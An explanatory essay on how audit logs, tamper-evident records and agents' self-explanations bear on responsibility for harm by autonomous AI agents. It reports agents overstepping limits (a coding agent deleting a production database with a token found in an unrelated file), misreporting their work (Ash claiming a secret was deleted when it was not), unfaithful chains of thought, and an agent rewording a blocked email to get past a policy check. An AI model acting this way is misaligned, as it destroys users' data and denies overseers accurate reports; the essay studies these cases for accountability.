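# Audit logs and responsibility for harm caused by autonomous AI agents

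## Agents, their logs and the parties who may answer for harm

An AI agent is software that carries out a task by acting through other software. It may query a database, send an email, change a file or make a payment, often without a person approving each step. Most agents leave a log, which is a stored record of the inputs the agent received, the actions it took, the results and any approvals people gave. Engineers and lawyers also use the terms "audit log", "decision log" and "audit trail" to mean roughly the same thing. If an agent emails a customer's file to the wrong person or pays the wrong bill, the log is the natural place to start finding out why.

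Do audit logs help show who is responsible when an agent causes harm, or do they let the organisations that run agents pass off their own design choices as unavoidable limits?

The best reason to trust logs is that software writes them as events happen, before anyone has a story to defend. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) treats records made at execution time as the minimum for accountability, because a system that caused harm can also generate a false explanation of it afterwards. However, the organisation running the agent usually decides both the agent's limits and the wording used to record them, so a setting that somebody chose can look like a fact about the world in the log. This is the best reason for suspicion, and the paper gives further support for it. It argues that a compulsory human review step often works as a liability shield, protecting a company from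 legal claims whether or not it took reasonable care, and that calling a system "autonomous" draws attention away from the people who trained it, set its permissions and deployed it.

### From one task to a chain of steps

Researchers have not settled on a definition of "agent". Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the disagreement back to the 1970s and find that leading companies still disagree. OpenAI calls agents "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition depends on whether the language model directs its own process and tool use. A program that runs unattended through a fixed script might meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) defines an agent as a system, powered by a language model, that can plan and act towards a goal over several rounds. Questions of harm mainly concern an agent's actions,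 which it takes through tool calls.

A tool call is one request by an agent to other software. The language model at the centre of an agent produces only text, but some of that text is a request that names a tool and the values to give it (for example, to look up order 4471 or refund £85). Separate software reads the request, runs the tool and returns the result to the model as text. The model uses that result to produce its next output, and the loop continues until the task is finished or something stops it.

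*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces one request through this loop and examines who is responsible for what at each stage. The agent software passes the user's request to the model, which sends back text and tool instructions. The agent software, which sits between the model and the tools, then either accepts the recommended action or does not, and the paper assigns responsibility for accepting it to that software. Software cannot be held responsible, so in practice this points to whoever built and configured it.

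People oversee an agent's actions mainly through approvals. An agent can be configured to hold a tool call until a named person approves it, but this setting is optional. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper on tracing fault in AI systems, cites OpenAI developer documentation that offers a range of approval policies, up to fully autonomous execution. The paper also describes commercial tools in which a single user instruction starts a team of sub-agents, each running tools without individual confirmation. One instruction can then lead to a very large number of actions that nobody reviewed, which makes it hard to say who caused what.

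### What a log looks like

The following lines are invented. They come from an online shop whose agent handles refunds.

| Time | Log entry | Software that wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Request received: order 4471 arrived broken, customer wants refund | Agent software |
| 10:02:13 | Model output: look up order 4471 (call A1) | Agent software |
| 10:02:14 | A1 result: total £85, delivered 3 June | Tool runner |
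| 10:02:17 | Model output: refund £85 (call A2) | Agent software |
| 10:02:17 | A2 on hold: refunds above £50 need approval | Permission checker |
| 10:04:40 | Staff member 12 approved A2 | Approval screen |
| 10:04:41 | A2 result: payment company accepted refund | Tool runner |

The agent software copied two of the model's outputs into the log, and the tool runner, the program that executes calls, recorded what the order database and the payment company returned. The model itself wrote none of the lines. If the agent later told the customer "I have refunded your £85", that message would be a self-report, an agent's statement about what it did or why. The last line of the log is a different kind of evidence for the same refund because it comes from software that handled the transaction.

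The labels A1 and A2 tie each request to its result. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for recording what software does, works in much the same way. It uses one record for the model's request for a tool call and another for the tool's execution, linked by a shared identifier. A companion document, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, adds fields for the agent's name and version, the model behind it and the conversation. These fields help show which agent acted if the company has replaced it by the time someone complains.

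A real log may hold much less than the sample. By default, OpenTelemetry leaves out the instructions to the model, the user's messages, the model's outputs, the values passed to a tool and the result it returned. A company must opt in to record them. There are good reasons for leaving this material out, since it is bulky, often sensitive and sometimes subject to privacy rules. But under those defaults, the shop's log would show that the agent called a lookup tool and then a refund tool, but not the £85 or the customer's complaint.

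*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that some logging systems record a whole run, while others capture only single calls to models or tools. A system may also record any reasoning the model writes out before it acts (its chain of thought), or the permissions under which it acted. The survey treats permissions as a separate category, which covers the access someone had granted and the constraints that applied. In the shop's log, only the "on hold" line contains any information about permissions.

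Logs are meant to make an agent system auditable, which means that it leaves enough trustworthy evidence for an outsider to judge what happened and who answers for it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, which it breaks down into five conditions. The paper calls for a record of actions, including tool calls, file operations, database queries, approvals and handoffs between agents, but not of every internal state of the model.

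Auditability is one of ten principles in a report on managing the risks of agents, a companion to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which is a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Under this principle, authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both while it runs and afterwards. The report says that companies that build agents should design logging that captures inputs, tool calls, outputs, outcomes and reasoning. Companies that use them should adapt the logging to their own setting and make it tamper-evident, so that later changes to the record can be detected. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating layer must keep the audit trail coherent. The wording leaves open whether a stranger harmed by the agent counts as an authorised party.

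### Who the parties are

The developer is the organisation that builds the model or the agent product. For the shop's refund agent, this could be two companies, one that trained the language model and another that built a customer-service product with it. The deployer is the organisation that runs the agent and sets its permissions, tools and instructions. In this example the deployer is the shop, where somebody set the £50 threshold for requiring approval of a refund.

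European law makes nearly the same distinction in different terms. The EU's AI Act, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 3*, defines a "provider" as a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A "deployer" is a person or body that uses the system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A bank that builds an agent for its own back office is therefore both a provider and a deployer. Someone who runs a shopping agent at home is neither, although that person still chooses what the agent may spend.

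Another party is the tool provider, such as a payment company, which runs software that the agent calls. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* notes that users have normally accepted terms that put the risk on them. If a tool fails to meet a user's mistaken expectation, the user's responsibility is unchanged, unless the tool falls short of a best effort to do what its provider advertised. This seems right between parties who agreed to the terms, but it protects the provider much less against claims from people who never agreed to them.

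The user gives the agent its task. The human approver, if there is one, must approve a held action before it goes ahead. Staff member 12 had a little over two minutes to consider the refund, and the log does not show what was on the screen. Approvers are obvious candidates for what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the moral crumple zone, the position of a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having little control over it.

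The injured person may not be any of these parties. Nian and colleagues imagine a company's agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. The customers in those records presumably have the most to complain about, but they gave the agent no instructions and may not know that it exists. Nian and colleagues describe responsibility in such cases as a chain from user to agent to skill (an add-on that gives an agent a new ability) to tool to outside service, sometimes with an approver in between.

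The agent is not on the list of those who may have to answer for harm, because it has no money to pay damages and no legal duties to breach. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts it, an agent "can owe nothing", so the law has to place the duty on somebody else. In 2024, Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and lost. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) discusses that case alongside *Mobley v Workday*, in which a federal court in California allowed a claim that a company selling AI software for screening job applicants had acted as the employer's agent, in the older legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf. The court did not find the company liable, but its ruling suggests that claims can be brought against the firm that supplied a system as well as the one that deployed it.

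### Cause, blame, answerability and liability

"Who is responsible?" can mean at least four things, and a log bears on each of them differently.

Causing a harm is the simplest form of responsibility for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion. That person caused the explosion, but if they had no reason to expect it, they may not be morally responsible for it, or at least not blameworthy. Philosophers often take moral responsibility to require both control over one's action and knowledge of its consequences, or at least the means of knowing them. A log of tool calls is good evidence of what caused a harm, but weaker evidence of what the person who set up the agent knew or should have known at the time.

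*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between people or institutions in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a parliament. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An operator who has to explain their conduct to an inquiry has been held accountable even if the inquiry clears them. Bovens argues that transparency is not enough, because publishing information does not by itself put anyone in front of a forum that can question them. By that standard, even a flawless log does not make anyone accountable if it sits in a company's own storage and no outsider can ask about it.

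Computer scientists sometimes use "accountability" in a narrower sense. Nian and colleagues use it to mean that an auditor can determine whether a system complied with policy and can assign responsibility for violations. Such evidence is useful, but this definition lacks Bovens's last element, the prospect of consequences.

Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty, and it does not always coincide with blame. The maker of a faulty switch may owe damages for an explosion even if it took every care, because many legal systems hold producers liable for defects in their products without proof of fault. This is called strict liability. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by December 2026, extends strict liability to software and AI. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the directive covers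 even defects that arise from what a system learns after its release. A manager, on the other hand, can behave badly and owe nothing, for instance because no harm followed.

### An invented example: the pharmacy's delivery agent

In this invented example, a pharmacy uses an agent to fill and send out repeat prescriptions. Before each delivery, the agent looks up the patient's current prescription in the pharmacy's database. The pharmacy limits it to 60 lookups a minute. When requests exceed that limit, the agent fills the extra orders without waiting, using a copy of the database saved the day before.

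One morning, requests arrive at 200 a minute for ten minutes, 2,000 in all. The agent looks up 600 of them in the live database and fills the other 1,400 from yesterday's copy. Two per cent of those 1,400 prescriptions had changed since the copy was made, so 28 patients get the wrong dose. The log contains the entry "rate limit reached, cached record used".

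## What a log must contain to support a finding of responsibility

The pharmacy's log entry, "rate limit reached, cached record used", is accurate but of little use to an auditor. It omits how old the cached record was, who had set the limit and whether anyone had approved filling prescriptions this way. Nian and colleagues systematically describe what an agent's log would need to contain, starting with the finding an audit has to produce and working back to the evidence for it.

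### The five conditions

They write the finding as a verdict with five parts:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action under examination, c is its context, and ν (nu) is the ruling under a stated policy, either "comply" or "violate". The responsible component or chain of components is r, and σ (sigma) is the guarantee that nobody has altered the record. Each part requires the log to meet a condition.

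The condition for s is *action recoverability*, which means that the actions that matter must appear in the log with enough detail to reconstruct them. The paper measures coverage (whether the actions appear) separately from fidelity (how much of the necessary detail each entry holds), because a log can score well on one and badly on the other. Suppose that reconstructing a filled prescription takes five details: the order number, the time, the source of the patient's record, the age of that record and the dose. If the pharmacy's log has an entry for each of the 2,000 orders, it scores 100% for coverage. If the entries for the 1,400 cached orders hold only the order number, time and source, each scores 60% for fidelity and lacks the record's age and the dose, which are the details that explain the wrong doses.

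*Lifecycle coverage* supplies the context, c. In the paper's example of an agent that emails customer data, the log might show a database query followed by an email but omit that a policy check blocked the agent's first draft, that the agent reworded it and tried again, and that a person approved the second attempt. Without a record of those steps, nobody can tell an ordinary email from one that got around a safeguard. Current tools rarely record retries, fallbacks and approvals as distinct phases. In the pharmacy case, all of the wrong doses came from a fallback.

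*Policy checkability* means that an auditor can work out ν mechanically from the log. The paper limits this to structural policies, which are rules that a program can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval from the user". This excludes a rule against disclosing anything that could identify a customer, and it excludes the question of whether somebody took reasonable care, which is central to most negligence claims.

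*Responsibility attribution* fills in r. The log must preserve the whole chain, from the user to any outside service an agent calls, because a log of only the last call identifies the executor but no one earlier in the chain.

*Evidence integrity*, the condition for σ, has four levels. At level 0, people with access can alter entries without detection. At level 1, the storage lets people add entries but not delete or reorder old ones. At level 2, each entry carries a fingerprint of the one before it. At level 3, digital signatures let outsiders check the record without relying on the system that produced it. The other four conditions depend on this one because even a complete log proves little if somebody could have rewritten it.

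A run counts as auditable if it passes a threshold on every condition. The paper leaves the thresholds to each deployment and gives no guidance on setting them, so a deployer could set them low enough to call a sparse log auditable.

### One missing field

A policy check can also have a third outcome, "undecidable from the record", which the paper writes as ⊥. By Proposition 1, this is the outcome whenever a field needed to decide the policy is missing from the record of every step in the run that could supply it.

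Deciding π requires every field in F to appear in at least one record of the steps in S. One field appears in none of these records, so π cannot be decided from them. Adding more entries of the same kind does not help, because they would lack the same field.

Suppose the pharmacy has a rule against filling a prescription from a record more than 12 hours old unless a pharmacist approves it. To check an order against this rule, an investigator needs to know how old the record was and whether a pharmacist approved the order. The log contains neither fact, so the investigator cannot tell from it whether any of the 1,400 cached orders broke the rule, and more entries of the same kind would not help.

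The proposition nearly restates its own definitions, and Nian and colleagues say it is not a deep result. It is slightly too strong for some rules. If a rule requires both a fresh record and a pharmacist's approval, a logged refusal shows a violation however old the record is. "Undecidable" here means undecidable from the log alone. An investigator can still question staff or ask the database company for its records, although by then people know what went wrong and have reason to remember events in their own favour.

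The proposition is most useful before an accident. A deployer can write down the questions an injured person would ask and check whether its log format has the fields to answer them. For the pharmacy, the missing fields would include these:

| Missing field | Question it would help to answer | When the fact arose |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the copied record | Was the record too old to rely on? | During the run |
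| Dose filled for each order | Which patients got the wrong dose? | During the run |
| Alerts sent, and who received them | Could staff have stopped the deliveries? | During the run |
| Who set the limit at 60 a minute, when and why | Could the pharmacy have set it higher? | Before the run |
| Who decided that the agent should use the copy and not wait | Did anyone consider the risk of outdated doses? | Before the run |
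| Earlier occasions when requests exceeded the limit | Did the pharmacy have any warning? | Before the run |

### How hash-chaining and signing protect a log

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find other data with a matching hash. In a hash-chained log, every entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Here are three entries from the pharmacy's morning, with invented hashes much shorter than real ones.

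| Entry | Content | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:04:10, order 611, live record used | none | 4a1f |
| 2 | 09:04:11, order 612, rate limit reached, cached record used | 4a1f | 9c07 |
| 3 | 09:04:12, order 613, rate limit reached, cached record used | 9c07 | e2b8 |

The program computes the hash 4a1f from entry 1 and writes it into entry 2. It then computes the hash 9c07 from entry 2, including 4a1f, and writes that into entry 3. Suppose somebody at the pharmacy then changes entry 2 to "live record used". The hash of entry 2 becomes, say, 51d3, but entry 3 still contains 9c07, so anyone who recomputes the hashes will find the mismatch.

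A careful forger would then replace 9c07 with 51d3 in entry 3. This also changes the hash of entry 3, but there is no entry 4 to expose the change, so the chain is consistent again. The forgery can be detected only if someone outside the forger's control has kept a copy of the original hash, e2b8.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, found the same weak spot at the end of the chain. They tampered with a log of 10,000 artificial events at ten different positions. A plain hash chain caught 90% of edits and deletions, missing those that affected the final entry. It caught none of the cases in which the log's owner kept two internally consistent versions of events to show to different people. Their full system, which also seals entries in batches and publishes a hash of each batch on a public blockchain, caught every attempt. They estimate that this costs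 about $2.30 per 100,000 entries at the fees they assumed. Parties who already trust the same auditor or timestamping service could lodge the hashes there instead.

A digital signature adds evidence of who wrote an entry. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, sets out the steps. The recording software assembles the entry and converts it to a standard form, so that differences in layout cannot affect the hash. It then computes the hash, signs it and attaches the signature. The next entry's hash covers the whole entry, including the signature, so removing the signature later would break the chain.

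The pharmacy will struggle to deny having written its three entries if it signs them and sends them to a regulator that evening. But if it keeps both the log and the signing key to itself, it can rewrite the entries and sign them again. Nian and colleagues also point out that a signature added later cannot show that nobody changed the log before it was signed.

Neither technique shows that an entry was true when it was written. If a fault caused the software to write "live record used" for every order, the chain would preserve the mistake. The techniques also don't show that the log is complete, because an action that bypasses the recording software leaves no entry and breaks no link. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from the goals of their system. They also accept that nobody can trust entries written after an attacker has taken over the machine. As one remedy,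 they suggest running the recorder on hardware that can prove to outsiders which code it is running, but they have not built this.

A log's value as evidence therefore depends heavily on which software writes the log and who owns it. Sharif recommends a separate component, such as a gateway that all the agent's requests pass through, arguing that it has no incentive to leave anything out. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose that the user's software, the agent and each outside service keep their own records, linked by a shared identifier. They argue that an agent that records itself can produce useful data but not evidence that would settle a dispute with an outsider.

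This separation guards against a faulty or compromised agent, but not necessarily against the deployer. If the pharmacy owns the gateway, it still controls the record. The database company's own records would be better evidence of whether the pharmacy could have had more than 60 lookups a minute.

### How far existing tools get

Nian and colleagues support their framework with three sets of results. In the first, a program called Agent Audit scanned the code of six prominent open-source agent projects and reported 617 security findings. It classed 269 of them as critical, and 64% of all the findings concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. These findings measure security, not auditability. Nian and colleagues argue that a system with insecure tools is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. This is plausible, but a project could have weak input checks and excellent logs.

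The number also warrants some caution because only 134 of the findings were in the program's highest confidence tier. When a later version scanned a different platform, the AI assistant OpenClaw, automatic sorting dismissed 615 of 680 findings as likely false alarms.

Aegis is software that sits between a model and its tools and checks each call against the deployer's policies. It allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes a signed, hash-chained log entry. Over 1,000 calls, this added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks that the researchers had chosen and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Its entries identify the component that made a call, but not the full chain of delegation behind it.

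Bindschaedler and colleagues measured an even smaller delay for their recorder, about 48 millionths of a second per event, mostly on artificial workloads. Delay is therefore a poor reason to record less, though storage and privacy may be better ones.

Their work also suggests that a log's structure affects how accurately it can be searched. They planted failures in artificial logs and searched for the safety checks that had applied. A text search of a plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search of structured fields returned only correct results. The researchers wrote both the failures and the queries, so structured fields would probably offer a smaller advantage in a real investigation.

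Nian and colleagues also study what an auditor can recover when logs are missing. Their method, implicit execution tracing, hides a statistical pattern in each agent's choice of words. Someone with the right keys can later use the pattern to identify which agent wrote each passage. In teams of four to six agents, the method attributed text with an accuracy of 0.818 to 0.867, where 1 is perfect.

In a test that removed all agent identities, the method scored 21.51 to 24.45%, against 0 to 4.17% for other methods. A random guess among four to six agents would be right about 17 to 25% of the time. The other methods scored well below that, so the measure may be stricter than a simple share of correct answers, but a score this low is a weak basis for blaming anyone. The method also has to be in place before the agents start work, and it traces text rather than actions, so it would not help the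 pharmacy's patients.

The same researchers wrote the paper, built all three tools and tested each one separately. They have not yet carried out a complete audit of a deployed agent, from log to verdict, and they did not examine any commercial systems.

### Decisions made before the log starts

The main gap is that a log of a running agent begins after the people in charge have made most of their design decisions. In Nian and colleagues' formal model, a run is a sequence of steps, each with a type, an input, an output, a time and a context. The chain of responsibility for a step goes back to whoever originated the task. At the pharmacy, it might go from the database tool to the agent to the patient who asked for a repeat prescription. The employee who set the limit of 60 lookups a minute is not on the chain, because doing so was not a step in the run.

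The pharmacy's agent could therefore pass every threshold in the framework even though nothing in its log showed that somebody had chosen the limit. Proposition 1 does not help either, since it assumes that at least one step in the run could bear on the policy. The framework would allow the pharmacy to add its current settings to every entry, but repeating "limit: 60 a minute" 2,000 times would still not show who chose the number or what else they could have done. A reader could think the limit was fixed rather than chosen, even though every entry was true.

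Draft technical standards fill part of the gap. Sharif's draft recommends, but does not require, that the first entry of each session include a hash of the agent's configuration. Investigators can use the hash to confirm that a given configuration file was the one in use, but if nobody kept the file, they cannot recover its contents from the hash. The draft also has an entry type for configuration changes, but the old and new settings are optional, and there is no field for who made the change.

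Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose recording every grant, narrowing or withdrawal of permission, so that an auditor can work out what the agent had authority to do at any point in a run. The format used by Bindschaedler and colleagues includes the policy version that applied and the prompt that a human approver saw. In the online shop example, this would have preserved what was on the screen when staff member 12 approved the refund. Other IETF drafts, including *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) and *AIVS* (Stone, 2026), offer further formats. All of these drafts are still working documents.

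ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft international standard on logging, leaves the choice of events to an assessment of the system's risks, but requires the technical documentation to explain and justify the criteria used. That explanation could be valuable evidence. If the pharmacy had decided not to log changes to its limits, it would have had to give its reasons before anyone was hurt. The draft also acknowledges that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running. This seems a fair excuse when a log is first found to lack something, but a much weaker one if it happens again. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the standard had reached its final-draft stage but was not yet finished.

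*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hash-chained trail that covers a model's whole life, from its training data through testing and deployment to monitoring and incident response. When someone approves a release or waives a normal safeguard, a separate entry records who made the decision, their reasons, what it covers and any conditions attached.

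In one scenario, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. When the customer complains months later, investigators can use the log to look up which version of the model was live, what instructions and settings it had, who approved its release and whether anyone had made changes since. Today they would often have to piece this together from configuration files, tracking software and emails. Even with the log, they would need to interview staff and study other logs to find out why this customer got bad advice.

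Suppose the pharmacy had kept such a trail before the accident, which we can place on 9 June. It might have included these invented entries:

| Date | Entry | Person responsible | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Lookup limit set to 60 a minute | Head of IT | Database company charges more above 60 |
| 3 March | Waiver until 30 April: agent may use yesterday's copy when over the limit | Operations manager | Avoid late deliveries |
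| 19 May | Alert closed without action: requests over the limit for four minutes | Duty engineer | No complaints received |

An auditor would then know that the limit depended on price, that permission to use the copy had run out, and that the pharmacy had received a warning three weeks before the harm. Different entries could have helped the pharmacy, such as a record that it had asked for a higher limit and the database company had refused.

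Ojewale and colleagues accept that the trail can establish the order of events but not what caused what. Their software is a proof of concept that implements part of the design, and their scenarios are hypothetical. The trail also follows the model rather than the individual run, so it lacks the agent's tool calls, retries and handoffs, as Nian and colleagues object. To connect the decision on 3 March to the 28 wrong doses, the pharmacy would need both the trail and a record of the agent's runs, linked by an identifier for the deployment.

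The people who record reasons in an audit log may later have their own conduct questioned, so those reasons can be incomplete or self-serving. A reason recorded before an accident is still better evidence than one offered afterwards.

Some design choices would not produce a log entry. If 60 a minute was the software's default setting and nobody at the pharmacy ever looked at it, there would be no change to record. Ojewale and colleagues suggest requiring high-risk systems to have an approval entry before any deployment entry. If the pharmacy launched its agent without anyone approving it, the missing approval would then be visible in the trail.

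## Agents' explanations of themselves as evidence

After an accident, an investigator can ask an agent why it acted. The agent usually answers at once and in plain language, which makes its answer easier to read than a log and tempting to treat as testimony. The investigator may have three records of the same action, made at different times and in different ways.

Suppose the pharmacy's agent is refused a lookup in the live database and fills order 612 from yesterday's copy. Other software records both events. Just before filling the order, the model may have written a chain of thought, such as "Lookup refused. Yesterday's copy should be close enough." The next day a manager asks the agent why it did this, and it replies, "I should have waited for the live record."

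A record made by software other than the agent is the best evidence of what happened. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing agents' actions, proposes that this record cover each tool call, its output, and the output's effect on later steps. The effect is hard to record because software can log that an output went into the model's next input, but not whether it changed what the model did.

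The chain of thought is evidence of what the model wrote before it acted. In this example, it would show that the model had mentioned the record's age, so anyone monitoring that text could have caught the problem. It would not establish that the model used the copy for the reason it gave.

An answer given the next day is even weaker evidence. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model produces an explanation by the same process as its original output, without access to information about that process. If the manager asks in a new session, the model may have only the log to go on, in which case its answer is another interpretation of the log.

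### Experiments on chains of thought

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it includes the factors that drove the output. To test for this, they need to know one of those factors in advance, so they plant one.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered every question without a hint and then again with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, another to the model's own choice in an earlier conversation, and another to a break-in to the answer key. When a model switched to the hinted answer, Young checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint.

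Models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where they switched answers. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models did not consistently have higher rates. Models acknowledged the break-in hint 79.4% of the time but the supposed earlier answer only 35.5% of the time. Some of the switches may have happened by chance, in which case the hint had no influence to acknowledge.

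Young borrowed the design from a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, which found much lower acknowledgement rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%. He suggests that the results differ because his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed between the studies, and he counted more things as acknowledgement.

Young scored every case in two ways, and the choice of method made a large difference. One method first searched for keywords, such as "professor", and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. The other had a single model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the answer depended on the hint. For the professor hint, the first method gave a rate of 97.3% and the second 53.9%. A chain of thought can easily mention the professor without acknowledging that the hint determined the answer.

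These results come from exam questions rather than refunds or deletions, and the models are no longer the newest. But they suggest that investigators should treat what a chain of thought includes differently from what it leaves out. If the pharmacy agent's chain of thought mentions an instruction to avoid late deliveries, investigators have good reason to look at who wrote it. The instruction may have led to the agent's choice even if the chain of thought doesn't mention it, so the omission should not count in the pharmacy's favor.

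The message an agent sends to its user leaves out even more. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched for hint-related words in both the chains of thought and the final answers from the same experiment. In 55.4% of the 10,506 cases where the model followed the hint, such words appeared only in the chain of thought. In another 11.8%, they appeared in neither. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, followed hints 819 times and never mentioned one in its answer. These omissions may not be concealment, because the models were asked to pick an answer but weren't asked to justify it. Still, a company that stores only its agent's final messages discards much of the evidence.

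There is also evidence in favour of self-explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They asked 18 models to make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. Other models then had to predict the first model's answer to a slightly different case, once with the explanation and once without it. The researchers scored the explanations as follows, where A is the share of correct predictions:

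gain = (A with explanation − A without) / (1 − A without)

If predictions are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 84% with it, the explanation has removed a fifth of the errors, a gain of 20% (0.04/0.20). The actual gains ranged from 11% to 36.5%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations of the same answer written by other models, even stronger ones. This is evidence against the view that a model has no special access to how it reached an answer. But 5% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next case wrong.

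The way people ask also affects the answer. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) reports a small test in which language models had to explain another system's actions, all of which were demonstrably wrong. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified 16 of the 20 actions, and Gemini justified 19, with explanations such as caution about cost or following a forecast. Asking for an explanation seems to have been enough to make the models defend the mistakes, though all three are older models and 20 cases are too few to rank them.

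### Agents that reported success

In February 2026, *Agents of Chaos* tested agents that had email accounts, chat accounts, file storage and the ability to run commands on their own machines. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed that it had not.

One researcher emailed a secret to an agent called Ash and later asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting email because its setup was incomplete. When the researcher pressed it, Ash offered what it called a "nuclear" option, got the researcher's approval and wiped its own email software, which cut off its access to email. It then reported that the secret was gone, but Ash's owner opened the mailbox on the email company's website and found the message still there.

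Ash misreported the outcome and gave no hint of the missing tool, which was the owner's responsibility. The owner could expose the error only because the email company kept its own copy of the mailbox.

In another case, a researcher accused Ash of violating his privacy by naming him in a public post. Ash apologised and made larger and larger concessions. It promised to leave the server, although only an administrator could remove it. It also told him that "the record is gone", but it had removed the names only from its stored files, and they were still in the text of the conversation it was working from. Ash announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, but each time it responded again when somebody new spoke to it.

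The researchers looked for examples of failure and did not estimate how often agents fail. They also ignored their software's security advice, which warns against letting strangers talk to an agent. The cases therefore show that false reports of success happen, but not that they are common in a careful deployment.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, had an agent working on a routine task in a staging environment, a test copy of the system that customers do not use. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane described what happened next in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

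The agent found a mismatch in its login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. This required an API token, a string of characters that gives access to another company's software, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed every other action in the account, including deletion. The agent sent one request, and Railway's software carried it out without requiring confirmation. The whole process took nine seconds and deleted the live customer database along with its backups, which were on the same volume.

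The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of them. Crane believed his newest usable backup was three months old and spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Crane also asked the agent to explain the deletion. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked, and that nobody had asked it to delete anything. It added, "I violated every principle I was given," and listed its failures.

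Parts of this confession are easy to check. The chat history would show whether anybody had asked for a deletion, and the configuration files would show what rules the agent had. The claim that it guessed is harder to check because it concerns what led to the action. The best evidence would be the chain of thought from just before the deletion, which Crane did not include in his post.

Even the agent's admission that it broke a rule is weaker evidence than it seems. The agent quoted a rule against destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, but deleting a Railway volume is not a git command. The agent argued correctly that the deletion was far worse than anything the rule named, but this also means the rule had a gap. An investigator would want to know why whoever wrote the rule covered code and not databases. The confession draws attention away from that question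 by treating the gap as the agent's fault.

A few days later, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gave Railway's account. It reported that the company had recovered all the data because it keeps separate disaster backups at another site. Crane had complained that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but accepted that the process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. As he describes them, most of the narrower tokens limit where they work rather than what they can do, so he and Crane may both be right.

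He also disclosed that customers had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through Railway's website, while deletions made through the API took effect immediately. Railway therefore already had a safeguard that would have saved the database, but had not applied it to the API, which the agent used. By 1 May, according to a notice from Railway (2026), API deletions had the same 48-hour delay.

The table compares the confession with the conditions that Crane and Railway described.

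| Condition | In the confession? | Who set it or left it in place |
|---|---|---|
| A token made for web domains could delete databases | No | Railway designed the tokens; PocketOS created this one |
| The token was in a file the agent could read | No | PocketOS |
| The API deleted volumes with no confirmation or delay | No | Railway |
| Backups disappeared along with the live data | No | Railway; PocketOS had no recent copy elsewhere |
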